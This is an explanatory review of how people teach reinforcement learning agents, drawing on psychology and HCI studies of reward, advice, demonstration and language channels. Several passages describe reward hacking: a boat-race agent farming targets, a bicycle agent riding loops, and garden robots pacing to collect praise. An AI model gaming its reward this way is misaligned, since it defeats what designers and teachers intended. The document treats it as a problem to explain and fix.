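# How people teach reinforcement learning agents: what cognitive psychology and human-computer interaction contribute

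## What it takes for a person to teach a reinforcement learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program or the robot it controls tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to get larger numbers. In the standard case, a programmer sets the rule for those numbers in advance and nobody needs to watch. Since about 2000, researchers have also built agents that learn partly or wholly from people, who may praise or scold the agent, show it the task, take over when it goes wrong, or pick the better of two attempts. These teachers usually know the task but often know little about machine learning, so the subject draws on cognitive psychology, which studies how people think and learn, and human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use machines.

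### A robot, a path and a garden

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a path into the house and stay out of her flowerbeds. We can replace the dog with a robot and the yard with a three-by-three grid of square tiles. The robot starts at the bottom left, and the door is at the bottom right. The garden between them covers the centre tile and the one below it. The path goes around the garden, up the left side, across the top and down the right. The door is six steps away by the path and two through the garden.

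The robot is the agent and the yard is its environment. The state is the agent's situation at one moment, which here is the tile the robot stands on. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the usual theory, in which a state must contain everything from the past that affects the future. The tile is enough here because the robot's next moves do not depend on how it got there. An action is a move to a neighbouring tile. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function from the agent's internal state to an action. The reward is the number that follows an action.

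The agent tries to accumulate reward over time, so what matters to it is the return:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each further step of delay.

Suppose the programmer sets a reward of 1 for reaching the door and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. From the start, reaching the door on the sixth step is worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while taking the shortcut and reaching it on the second step is worth 0.9. An agent that learns well will therefore trample the flowers, and this is not an error, because the reward did not account for flowers. So the programmer adds a penalty for each step onto a garden tile. A penalty of 0.2 is too small because the shortcut is still worth 0.7. A penalty of 0.4 lowers that to 0.5, and the robot keeps to the path.

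This works only for an agent with that discount factor. With γ = 0.5 and the same penalty, the path is worth about 0.03 and the shortcut 0.1, so the robot cuts through the garden again. A teacher can't see a robot's discount factor, so one who scolds two identical-looking robots in the same way may succeed with one and fail with the other without knowing why.

Algorithms differ in how they get from experience to a policy. A common one is Q-learning, which Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, chose for their study of human teachers. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Each entry estimates the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After every step the agent adjusts one entry:

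new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·highest Q in the next state)

The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far new experience moves the old estimate. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, a table full of zeros, and the original reward of 1 at the door, the robot's first walk along the path changes only the entry for the final step, which rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the entry for the step before it rises to 0.225. The information moves back one tile per walk, so the entry for the first step leaves zero only on the sixth. Learning would usually take longer than this, because the example assumes that the robot walks the path every time, and an agent that starts by wandering will seldom do so.

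### What a person can add

The simplest gain from a human teacher is early guidance. Someone standing in the yard can react to the robot's first step as soon as the robot takes it, long before the programmed reward has propagated back to that step. This matters more outside toy examples, where basic methods could need millions of trials (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*).

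A person can also supply what the programmer left out. To write a reward function for a complicated task, a designer has to foresee every obstacle and put a number on every trade-off between goals. In practice, designers write one, watch what the agent does, and rewrite it. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent in a boat race that learned to hit special targets along the track because those earned more reward than heading for the finish. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well in a way its designer never wanted. A person watching the race would have spotted the problem at once. The owner of the garden can also object when the robot crosses newly sown grass that no programmer had marked as garden. Some of what she wants is a matter of taste, such as how close the robot may come to the roses, and a programmer could learn that only by asking her.

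*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) adds safety to these advantages. When an agent learns by trial and error, a person who knows the surroundings can steer it away from trials that would end in catastrophe.

Adding human knowledge does not always help a reinforcement learning algorithm find a good policy faster, though Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest that it arguably would for any algorithm. An owner who scolds slightly too mildly, or so late that the agent associates the scolding with the wrong tile, may make the agent's behaviour worse. Human teaching is also expensive and inconsistent, so Baraka and colleagues want teachable robots to learn from few interactions and to reach much the same policy when the teaching varies a little.

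### Teaching and assisting

The owner could drive the robot to the door herself with a remote control. That would get it into the house without damaging the flowers, but tomorrow it might head straight for the garden again. She would have assisted the robot rather than taught it, because teaching is meant to change what the agent does later, when nobody helps.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, built this aim into the first version of the garden task. They told participants to train virtual dogs to reach the house independently, and in a second experiment they said that the dog would be tested on its own at the end. Without such an instruction, an experimenter cannot tell whether a participant who praises a step wants to change the learner's future behaviour or just to get it to the house this time.

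The two aims can require opposite actions. Chuang and colleagues give the example of a father who wants his daughter to learn to forage for berries. He could feed her by leading her to a bush, but to make her a forager he has to get her to leave a good bush and look for another. Their training task poses the same conflict. A virtual dog stands in a row of four tiles, one step from its door, and the teacher must train it to go home from every tile. The dog will never learn what to do on the far tiles unless it visits them. The teacher therefore first has to reward it for walking away from home or punish it for going in, which an assistant would have no reason to do.

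For the same reason, an agent's performance with a person's help is poor evidence of how well the person has taught it. The remote-controlled robot would perform perfectly no matter what it had learned.

### What the two disciplines ask

Cognitive psychologists ask how people choose what to tell a learner and what they assume about it. A teacher always has some mental model of what the agent knows and how it learns, even if she has never put it into words. When Fido's owner gives him a biscuit for a step along the path, she may intend it as a reward that makes the step worth repeating, or as a message that the step was right. Ho, Cushman and colleagues ran experiments to separate these possibilities and found a strong bias towards the message. This matters for the algorithm because the formula for the return treats every number as a reward.

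Chuang and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal teacher who can see the agent's table of estimates and knows exactly how each reward will change it. Such a teacher needs the same expected number of steps to train any Q-learning agent, whatever its learning rate and discount factor, provided the agents start with the same ranking of actions. So if people find some of these agents easier to teach than others, the difference is not intrinsic to the agents. Chuang and colleagues take it as a sign of what people assume about learners, but it could also reflect how hard the calculations are to do in one's head.

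HCI researchers ask what people can perceive, express and keep doing through an interface. An owner training a robot from her window may not be able to see which tile it is on, or tell whether it turned left by chance or because it has learned to. With only two buttons, good and bad, she cannot say that the path is fine except where it is wet. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that feedback always arrives after the action it concerns, and that it may refer to one moment or to a whole stretch of behaviour. Teachers also lose focus and motivation when the set-up is cumbersome, according to *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026).

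The questions overlap in practice. Suppose the owner scolds the robot two steps after it enters the garden. She may have waited deliberately to judge the whole detour, or she may have fumbled for the button. The agent receives the same number either way, but the first case calls for an algorithm that spreads the scolding over the detour, and the second calls for a better button.

### From shared rewards to robots and language models

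Robots that learn from demonstrations came before agents that people reward, and date back to early work on programming by demonstration. People began rewarding agents around 2000. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count Cobot, a software agent that Isbell and colleagues presented in 2001, among the first reinforcement learning systems with a person in the loop. Many users jointly created its reward function. The name "interactive reinforcement learning" came later. Over the next two decades, roboticists, HCI researchers and game researchers took up the idea, often testing it on small problems such as grid worlds, a simplified Pac-Man and a simulated kitchen, or on the small humanoid robot Nao.

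The field has since split. Developers of language models adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model of people's judgements and then trains the agent to score well on it. In the December 2025 version of his overview, Murphy treats human feedback as one of several sources of reward for language models, alongside feedback from other AI systems and rewards that a program can verify. In robotics, people still teach agents live, but Baraka and colleagues warned in 2025 that enthusiasm for massive pre-collected datasets was pushing interactive teaching aside. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that live teaching requires constant vigilance, which brings fatigue, delay and high costs and so limits how long and how widely people can train robots this way. They designed their system, AutoSERL,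 to get the benefit of corrections without a person in the loop. Other researchers are still trying to make better use of the teacher's time. *ReF-HIL* (2026) proposes one such method and cites four other papers from 2026 on learning from human interventions, preferences or online guidance.

### When a finding about human teaching carries over

Much of the psychological evidence comes from people who taught other people, or who trained virtual dogs in short online sessions. A designer who wants to apply it to a household robot or a language model needs to check three conditions.

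The agent must interpret the teacher's signals as the teacher expects. If the owner uses biscuits to communicate but the robot treats them as rewards to maximize, her teaching can fail even if it would work very well for a human pupil. Hilpert and colleagues point to recent work which suggests that such mismatches are systematic. That makes them worse than random errors, which tend to cancel out, because a consistent misreading becomes more entrenched as feedback accumulates.

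The agent must also represent the task in terms similar to its teacher's. The owner sees a garden, but an agent with a plain table has separate entries for each tile. A scolding on the centre tile doesn't change the entries for the tile below it, whereas a child would need to be told only once. In their 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that their learner models did not generalize from one path tile to another, and that teachers may well expect a learner to do so. An agent that can generalize may still group situations in ways its teacher would never guess, such as by colour when she had in mind what was growing there.

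The setting must resemble the one researchers studied. Most of these experiments had one teacher, who was present while the agent learned, and a short task. Baraka and colleagues include mutual influence in their definition of interactive robot learning, in which the person affects what the robot does and the robot's behaviour affects what the person does next. Someone who compares two answers from a language model, and never sees what the model learned from the last comparison, cannot notice a misunderstanding and adjust. A person who supervises a robot for a whole working day could notice one, but may be too tired to do so.

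Hilpert and colleagues raise a problem with live experiments in general that remains even when the setting is a close match. Teachers adapt to the faults of the agent they are teaching, so the results depend on both the people and that agent. The effects due to the agent may vanish when somebody improves the algorithm.

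## Choosing which kinds of message the teacher can send

A designer who wants people to teach an agent must first decide which channels to give them. Teachers might judge what the agent has just done, advise it on its next action, demonstrate the task, correct an attempt, or tell it something in words. A teacher who has only a button for praise will sometimes press it to mean something else, and the algorithm then has only the press to learn from.

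### What each channel carries and what it costs

The garden robot chooses among at most four moves on each tile. Suppose its owner has one button for good and one for bad, the simplest form of evaluative feedback. Each press carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. "Good" confirms the last move, but "bad" can leave three others open. She can give this feedback without knowing the way to the door, as long as she can tell whether a step was right. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier research used evaluative feedback more widely than advice, partly because it is easy to program. The algorithm can add 1 to the reward for "good" and subtract 1 for "bad". But generous praise can create a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its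 start with a net gain, so the agent keeps repeating it and never finishes.

Advice about the next action gives the robot more information. With n possible actions, a recommendation carries log₂(n) bits, which is two bits for four actions and three for eight. But the owner has to know the right action before the robot acts. The algorithm must also let her advice influence which action the robot chooses, and bad advice can do lasting harm because a robot that never tries an action she warned against cannot find out that it was the best one.

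*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as a sample of the best behaviour by the teacher's own standards, independent of anything the agent has tried. If the owner steers the robot along the path once, she shows it the right move for six tiles. She doesn't show it what to do on the two garden tiles, so a robot that slips into the flowers has no example of how to get out. She must also be able to control the robot well enough to perform the task, which is easy in a yard and much harder with a seven-jointed arm. The algorithm can copy her moves, or it can use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer the reward that would explain them. Several rewards could often explain the same moves. For example, she may have gone around the garden to spare the flowers, or because the ground there was muddy.

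A correction starts from something the agent did. The same paper defines it as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour, written ξ + Δξ > ξ, where ξ (xi) is the original stretch and Δξ is the change. The owner might nudge the robot back onto the path at the point where it turned off. She has to watch for the mistake, but she needs to fix only that part. The correction shows that the new version is better than the old one, much as her choice between two attempts would, but not that it is the best possible.

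The owner can use words for any of these jobs, and also to refer to things that are not there yet, such as the bed she will plant in spring. This takes her little effort. Most of the work falls to the designer, who has to connect "flowers" to something the robot can detect.

There are finer distinctions. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback on nine dimensions. One of them is intent: a person may be evaluating, instructing or describing, or may have no intention of teaching at all, as when someone grimaces at a clumsy robot. Other dimensions concern what the message is about, such as whether it covers one step or a whole walk, and whether the owner is judging that walk on its own merits or comparing it with yesterday's. In the formal account that Metz and colleagues give, every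 system needs a translation algorithm, which turns the raw input into a target (the behaviour the message concerns) and a value:

raw input → (target, value)

With a single button, the press supplies the value and the designer has to guess the target.

### Several meanings in one button

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested one such guess. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a simulated robot in an on-screen kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie, a Q-learning agent, had to combine flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The teachers used the mouse to send rewards anywhere between −1 and +1, but could not give Sophie orders or move anything themselves. They could send a reward in general or attach it to a particular object. The choice of object made no difference to the algorithm,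 which treated every reward as a judgement of what had just happened, but the experimenters recorded it to find out what people meant.

Most participants at some point rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. They were telling Sophie what to pick up next, since they can hardly have been praising the use of something Sophie had not used yet. They were also using a channel for feedback on past actions to guide future ones.

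In the garden example, suppose the robot has just stepped into the flowers on the centre tile, and its owner clicks "good" on the path tile above to invite it there. With a learning rate of 0.5, as before, and a table full of zeros, the algorithm raises the entry for stepping into the flowers to 0.5, just as it would if she had praised the robot for that step.

The rewards in Sophie's Kitchen were also mostly positive, at 69.8% on average. Bignold and colleagues later had ten people train a simulated car with approval and disapproval, and 66.22% of their messages were positive, with no participant below 57%. An agent that does most things right would earn mostly praise, but Thomaz and her colleagues already saw the imbalance in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. They suspected that people were trying to encourage the agent. When Thomaz and Breazeal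 added a separate way to encourage Sophie in a follow-up, the rewards became more balanced, though positive ones still outnumbered negative ones. So people had also been using rewards as encouragement, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole bias.

People also gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they had concluded that their rewards were working. An algorithm that interprets a step without feedback the same way throughout such a session will misjudge either the beginning or the end.

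Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), in *Teachable Robots*, then gave teachers a second channel. Clicking an object with the other mouse button directed Sophie's attention to it, and Sophie chose its next action from those involving that object. Rewards worked as before. With guidance, non-expert teachers needed about half as many training runs, and Sophie learned the task in an average of 368 actions instead of 816.

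Guidance gives Sophie new information as well as ending the confusion over rewards. A test with an expert user helps to separate the two effects. The expert followed a best-case procedure and so presumably did not put guidance into the rewards, yet the guidance channel still cut the number of actions by 39%, compared with 55% for non-experts. This rough comparison suggests that most of the benefit for non-experts came from the extra information and a smaller part from no longer misinterpreting rewards.

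### Judging the last action or advising on the next

Sophie's teachers could give both rewards and guidance, but Bignold and colleagues gave each person only one of the two channels. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning each trained a Q-learning agent on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two slopes until it has enough speed to climb out. At each step, the teacher had half a second to press a key. Ten students could approve or disapprove of the car's last action. The other ten could recommend left or right for its next action, and the car always followed the recommendation.

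The advisers were almost twice as accurate, as measured by the share of their messages that matched the known best policy. They also sent messages on more than twice as many steps and thought the agent followed them better. Yet both groups were about equally content with how much time they had spent.

Bignold and colleagues suggest that the difference in accuracy is mostly due to delay. The best action in Mountain Car is usually the same for many steps in a row, so "left" is still good advice if it arrives a step late. But an untrained car acts almost at random, so by the time "wrong" arrives, the car may have switched to the right action and be criticized for that instead. The garden robot has a milder version of this problem. "Up" is correct for two tiles along the left side of the garden, so a slow owner's first "up" is still correct when it arrives, but her next one arrives at the corner,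 where it is wrong. Advice would have little protection from delay in tasks where the right action changes at every step.

The study had so few participants that the researchers used a lenient significance threshold of p = 0.1146, which is exactly the p-value of one of their own comparisons. The difference in accuracy would be significant by any normal standard, but the difference in the proportion of steps on which people responded (p = 0.11) would not. All the participants had also heard the best strategy explained beforehand, which removed the main difficulty of giving advice. If the teachers had not known how to drive the car, the evaluative group might well have done better, since people can see that a car is stuck without knowing how to free it.

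### Telling the agent what matters

Advice about one action helps in one situation. The owner can say "up" on every tile of the path, or she can say that flowers are bad and let the robot work out the rest. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of message an instruction and the second a description, and examines when each is better.

In the foraging task, each of nine kinds of mushroom combines one of three colours with one of three patterns, and its reward is the sum of the values of its colour and pattern. A patch contains three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The speaker knows the values and can see the first patch. The listener, who doesn't know the values, receives one message and then picks a mushroom in that patch and perhaps in later ones that neither of them can see yet.

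An instruction names a mushroom. A listener who takes it literally picks that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. Any given mushroom grows in 28 of the 84 patches, so the instruction is no help in the other two thirds. A description gives the value of a single feature, such as −2 for blue. It helps whenever some of the mushrooms in the patch are blue and others are not, which is true of 63 patches. The horizon H is the number of choices the listener will make on the strength of the message, and the speaker tries to maximize

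(1/H) · reward in the present patch + (1 − 1/H) · average reward in a future patch

At H = 1 only the present patch counts, so no message is better than naming the best mushroom there. At H = 4 future patches carry three quarters of the weight, so a good description is more useful than an instruction, even if it concerns a colour absent from the present patch. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated speakers who could use both kinds of message and found that they sent only descriptions once H exceeded 2. This threshold depends on the number of options, because a description often identifies the best of three mushrooms anyway, and instructions become relatively more useful when there are more to choose from.

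People behave much like the model. In an experiment by Sumers and colleagues, 99 participants acted as foraging guides and each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions for those who would go on to one or three unseen patches. All but three participants used both kinds of message.

This regularity helps the learner, because the kind of message gives evidence of how far ahead the speaker is looking. Using the participants' messages, a literal listener earned an average of 0.79 in future patches, while a listener that inferred both the horizon and the values from each message earned 0.94. Sumers and colleagues then let agents keep learning from their own rewards, and measured how much they lost over 25 choices compared with always choosing the best mushroom. Agents lost 12.14 without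 a message, 10.23 with one message taken literally, and 9.55 with the inference, so most of the gain came from having a message at all.

Inference can also backfire. In the simulations, when the speaker cared only about the patch in view but the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener read general lessons into remarks about one mushroom and did worse than if it had taken them literally. A listener that inferred the speaker's horizon instead of assuming one avoided most of this risk.

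Instructions can therefore be enough for an owner who walks beside her robot every day, but an owner who wants to send it out alone should be able to describe what she cares about. Language is harder to use than the foraging task suggests, though. The guides chose from fixed menus, the listener already knew what every word referred to, and each choice took one step. After hearing that flowers are bad, the robot would still have to plan a six-step route.

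Neither paper compares language with demonstration. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) does, in two experiments in which people taught other people. In the first, with 416 participants, teachers conveyed concepts either in words or by example, and words worked better when the concepts were complex. In the second, with 568 participants, the researchers hid features such as shape and colour from the teachers. Teaching in words became much less effective, but teaching by example did not. Words had worked better in the first experiment because teachers could use them to state a rule in terms of features, while a learner who sees only examples has to infer the rule.

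An agent gets this advantage only if it can detect the features used in a rule. A robot that can't detect flowers gains nothing from a rule about them, though it could still copy a path around them. Some skills are also hard to describe. The owner would have trouble explaining how firmly to hold a glass but could quickly demonstrate it.

### What teachers send when they have a choice

With menus and buttons, people can use only the channels a designer has already picked. Hilpert and colleagues wanted to know what people would do without that restriction. They showed 34 online participants videos of two learning robots, a cleaning robot in a grid of tiles and an arm that had to push a box of medication across a table. The videos showed each robot early, midway and late in its training. After each video, participants described in their own words how they would help the robot learn better, giving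 204 answers in total.

The researchers found five kinds of teaching signal. Three are familiar from robot learning: evaluative feedback, corrective advice and demonstration. The fourth is information sharing, such as giving the robot a map of the dirty areas or telling it what its goal is. This suggests that people expect the robot to have some model of its world that it can add facts to, but a plain Q-learning agent has only its Q-table. The fifth is deliberate withholding, in which some participants left the robot alone so that it could become independent or show what it had learned.

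Many suggestions were to change the robot or its surroundings rather than to send it a message. Participants wanted to fit a better gripper, add sensors, rewrite the learning algorithm or take away some of the vases that the cleaning robot kept hitting. A wider choice of messages would not help teachers make these changes.

Participants could only watch, a design Hilpert and colleagues chose to see what people intend before the faults of a live agent make them adapt. The answers therefore tell us what people imagine doing. Participants did not have to steer a robot arm to give a demonstration, or keep teaching after the first failure. A single researcher did most of the coding, although colleagues reviewed it and 26 people checked the framework in a workshop. The study is good evidence that these signals come to mind unprompted, but it cannot show how often people would use them or which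 would teach the robot best.

Studies with working interfaces also suggest that people vary in how they teach. *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011) gave 44 people several techniques for teaching a simulated robot a complex task. Their styles varied considerably, including in how they organized their lessons and when they tested the robot. Hilpert and colleagues mention earlier work in which people tended to start with evaluative feedback and turn to demonstrations later. Both channels take effort in practice, so *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback* gave users a budget to divide between them. An interface that offers only one channel will suit only some people for part of the session.

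Recent systems increasingly combine different kinds of message. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections like those a person might give a robot that carries coffee too close to electronics. The system, FLEX, used each correction to change which features of the situation the robot takes into account, and used demonstrations to learn how to respond to them. With the participants' corrections, it had learned the intended reward on a physical robot arm by the end of each sequence. This combination fits with *Show or Tell?*, since words name the feature and the demonstration supplies the movement. However, experts provided the demonstrations, the experimenters set the preferences in advance, and the learning took place offline. The study therefore doesn't show whether one untrained person could provide both corrections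 and demonstrations, or would know when to use each.

### Deciding whether to add a channel

Designers can check their logs for the problem found in Sophie's Kitchen, where people used a narrow channel to send several kinds of message and the algorithm recognized only one. The signs are praise that arrives before the action it seems to fit, praise about an object the agent has not touched, and mostly positive feedback while the agent is mostly failing. Designers can also test for the problem with little effort by copying the 2006 experiment in a pilot. They would let teachers attach feedback to an object or a place, have the algorithm ignore that detail at first, and observe how teachers use the option.

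But each extra channel makes more work for both the teacher and the designer. The teacher has to learn it and choose between it and the others, often within a second. Even two simple buttons may differ in how easy they are to learn. Before the Mountain Car study's teaching session, people who were going to approve or disapprove felt they understood the problem better than those who were going to give advice, though afterward the two groups felt they understood it equally well. The designer needs another translation from raw input to target and value, which can go wrong in its own way, and a rule for handling conflicting messages, such as when the owner says "avoid the flowers" and then demonstrates a shortcut through them.

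Silence also becomes harder to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that when teachers volunteer feedback, an algorithm may treat silence as agreement. In the study by Hilpert and colleagues, this would be reasonable for the participant who was satisfied that the robot "has it all". But another participant stopped helping after reaching "the end of my wisdom", and treating that silence as agreement would reinforce the behaviour the teacher had been unable to correct. A button for "carry on, I'm watching" would distinguish the two cases, but it would also add a control to the interface.

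A more serious risk is that a rich interface can appear to work when it doesn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the studies, the robot did not learn from the teaching, but its gaze and scripted reactions made it seem responsive. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help it, but none of that effort improved what it did later. Physical correction, demonstration and spoken feedback did not make up for the missing link to learning, and in two of the studies users came to believe the robot was learning when it wasn't. The finished interface should therefore leave out any channel the algorithm doesn't use, including the ignored object clicks once a pilot is over.

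The evidence favours starting with few channels and adding one when designers see from the logs that teachers are trying to express something the existing channels don't allow. Guidance is the strongest candidate for the second channel, because teachers in Sophie's Kitchen improvised it and the agent learned faster once they had a channel for it. For an agent that will act alone for long periods, a way to describe what matters is probably more useful, provided the agent can detect the features people will mention. Demonstration is useful where the teacher can perform the task more easily than explain it. The case for offering all five channels at once is much weaker, because Sophie's teachers went from one channel to two, and none of the experiments above compares two with five on the same task.

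## Deciding what praise and punishment should mean to the agent

Even when the owner has only a "good" and a "bad" button, the designer has to decide how the agent interprets a press. The agent can treat it as a reward to accumulate, or as a sign that its last action was right or wrong. The buttons look the same to the owner either way, but a robot that treats presses as rewards can end up pacing back and forth outside the door forever.

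### Two ways to use the same press

In their 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues give a formula for each choice. A reward-maximizing agent assigns a value to every action a in every state s:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + the largest achievable sum of γ·f₁ + γ²·f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the teacher's feedback on the action itself, f₁ is the feedback on the next action, and so on. This is the usual return with the teacher's feedback in place of the programmed reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest value.

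A sign-reading agent (Ho and colleagues call it "action-signaling") assumes that the teacher has a target policy π* in mind, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which one:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(π*) is the probability the agent assigns to a policy before any feedback. Each further factor is the probability that the teacher would have given that feedback if π* were her target. In the experiments, the factor for feedback f was 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action matched the target and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it didn't. Full praise, f = 1, has a factor of 0.88 for a right action and 0.12 for a wrong one. Silence, f = 0, has a factor of 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't change the probabilities the agent assigns to policies.

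Suppose the garden robot stands on the last tile before the house. It can enter, step back along the path or turn into the garden, and at first it considers each move equally likely to be right. After the owner praises it once for entering, the probability that entering is right rises from 33% to 79%. If she later scolds it mildly for stepping back, with f = −0.5, the probability rises to 84%. From then on the robot enters. More praise would make it more certain that entering is right, but it has no reason to go back for more.

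The two kinds of agent behave alike when the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever. Their behavior can differ only when the task has several steps and the agent can return to an earlier state.

### How generous praise produces a loop

Suppose the owner gives +1 for each step forward along the path, −0.5 for each step back, and +1 for entering the house, which ends the walk. The robot is a reward maximizer with a discount factor of 0.9, and it has reached the last tile before the house. Entering is worth 1. Stepping back and then forward again is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, and it returns the robot to the same tile. The robot can then repeat the loop, with each repetition worth 0.81 times the one before because it comes two steps later. If the robot does this forever, the total is

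0.4 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.4 / 0.19 ≈ 2.1

That is more than twice the value of entering, so the robot paces back and forth. This is the positive reward cycle problem described in earlier sections.

The owner could stop the pacing by punishing backward steps more severely. With a penalty of p, pacing is worth (0.9 − p)/0.19. Once p reaches 0.71, that is no more than the reward of 1 for entering. A penalty that works on the last tile also works on earlier tiles, because the robot has more rewards for forward steps ahead of it there. She could instead keep the penalty at 0.5 and cut the reward for each forward step to about 0.76. Raising the reward for entering would also work, but it would have to exceed 2.1, which she can't give if her scale stops at 1.

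All these thresholds depend on the discount factor γ, which she can't see. The penalty must be at least γ² + γ − 1, which is 0.97 for a robot with γ = 0.99. For a robot with γ = 0.5, the minimum is negative, so the robot would enter the house even if she never punished it. Her original penalty of 0.5 is enough for any discount factor below about 0.82.

Programmers have fallen into the same trap. In the 1990s, an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle earned extra rewards for progress towards its goal, and learned to ride in a loop and collect them again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, provided a general remedy, potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) (phi), called its potential, and adds the following reward for a move from s to s′:

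F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the potential in the garden is minus the number of steps left to the door. It is 0 in the house, −1 on the last tile and −2 on the tile before. With γ = 0.9, the extra reward is +1 for entering from the last tile, −0.8 for stepping back, and +1.1 for stepping forward again. Pacing forever is then worth (−0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1)/0.19 = 1, the same as entering. When we add up the extra rewards over any walk, every potential cancels except the one at the start. The total is therefore the same under every policy, and only the programmed reward affects which policy is best. If it gives 1 for reaching the door, entering is worth 2 in total and pacing is still worth 1.

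Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs further knowledge of the task. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later showed that using the potentials to set the agent's initial Q-values has the same effect as potential-based shaping, without any extra rewards.

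Potential-based shaping works well for programmers but is hard for people to apply when they give feedback by pressing buttons. The owner in the example would have to give 1.5 for the first step along the path and 1 for the last, with penalties for stepping back that grow from 0.4 near the start to 0.8 near the door. Few people would do this unprompted. The guarantee that shaping never changes which policy is best is also a limitation. If the programmed reward doesn't account for flowers, the owner can't use shaped praise to keep the robot out of them. Shaped praise can still speed up learning when the programmed reward is correct.

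### What teachers do when an agent exploits their praise

Ho and colleagues used these loops to find out which kind of learner people have in mind. In their version of the yard, the house is in the top right corner, the path leads up the left side and along the top, and the garden covers the remaining four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 moves, each made by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. Using these answers, the researchers found at least one loop that gave a net reward, by the teacher's own judgment, in the feedback of 36 of the 39 teachers.

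The mixed scale might have confused people, since a shock seems like reinforcement and "good dog" like a message. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half had a scale of only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and half had only scolding and praise. The two groups produced loops about equally often, 36 of 40 and 35 of 40.

Teachers may start out generous and withdraw their rewards once the learner has learned the task. To test this, the researchers showed people a dog programmed to improve whatever feedback it got. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven game days in a row, teachers were giving smaller rewards for the correct steps before the last one, but these still averaged 0.43 on a scale that went up to 1. The total reward for one six-step loop through the garden, which had been clearly positive in the first experiment, was now about zero. So people withdraw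 rewards, but slowly, and other loops may still have given a positive total.

The strongest evidence comes from three experiments, each with 180 people, in which the learner actually learned from their feedback. The learners used six algorithms, of which four were reward maximizers and two were sign readers. One experiment used a virtual dog that moved at random a fifth of the time, and another used a dog that never did. The third used a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. People could teach both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching sign readers the whole task. The reward maximizers tended to keep collecting rewards along the path without finishing the task.

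Reward maximizers could be taught the task. Simulated teachers who punished wrong moves and rewarded only reaching the house succeeded with all six algorithms. People did not switch to this strategy. They lowered their rewards slightly over the days, but no more for the agents that were exploiting them than for the others. In the experiment without random moves, they even gave reward maximizers relatively more for the steps closest to the house. Teachers also did worse with agents that had a map of the yard and could plan ahead, which made them better at maximizing reward, than with agents that learned by trial and error.

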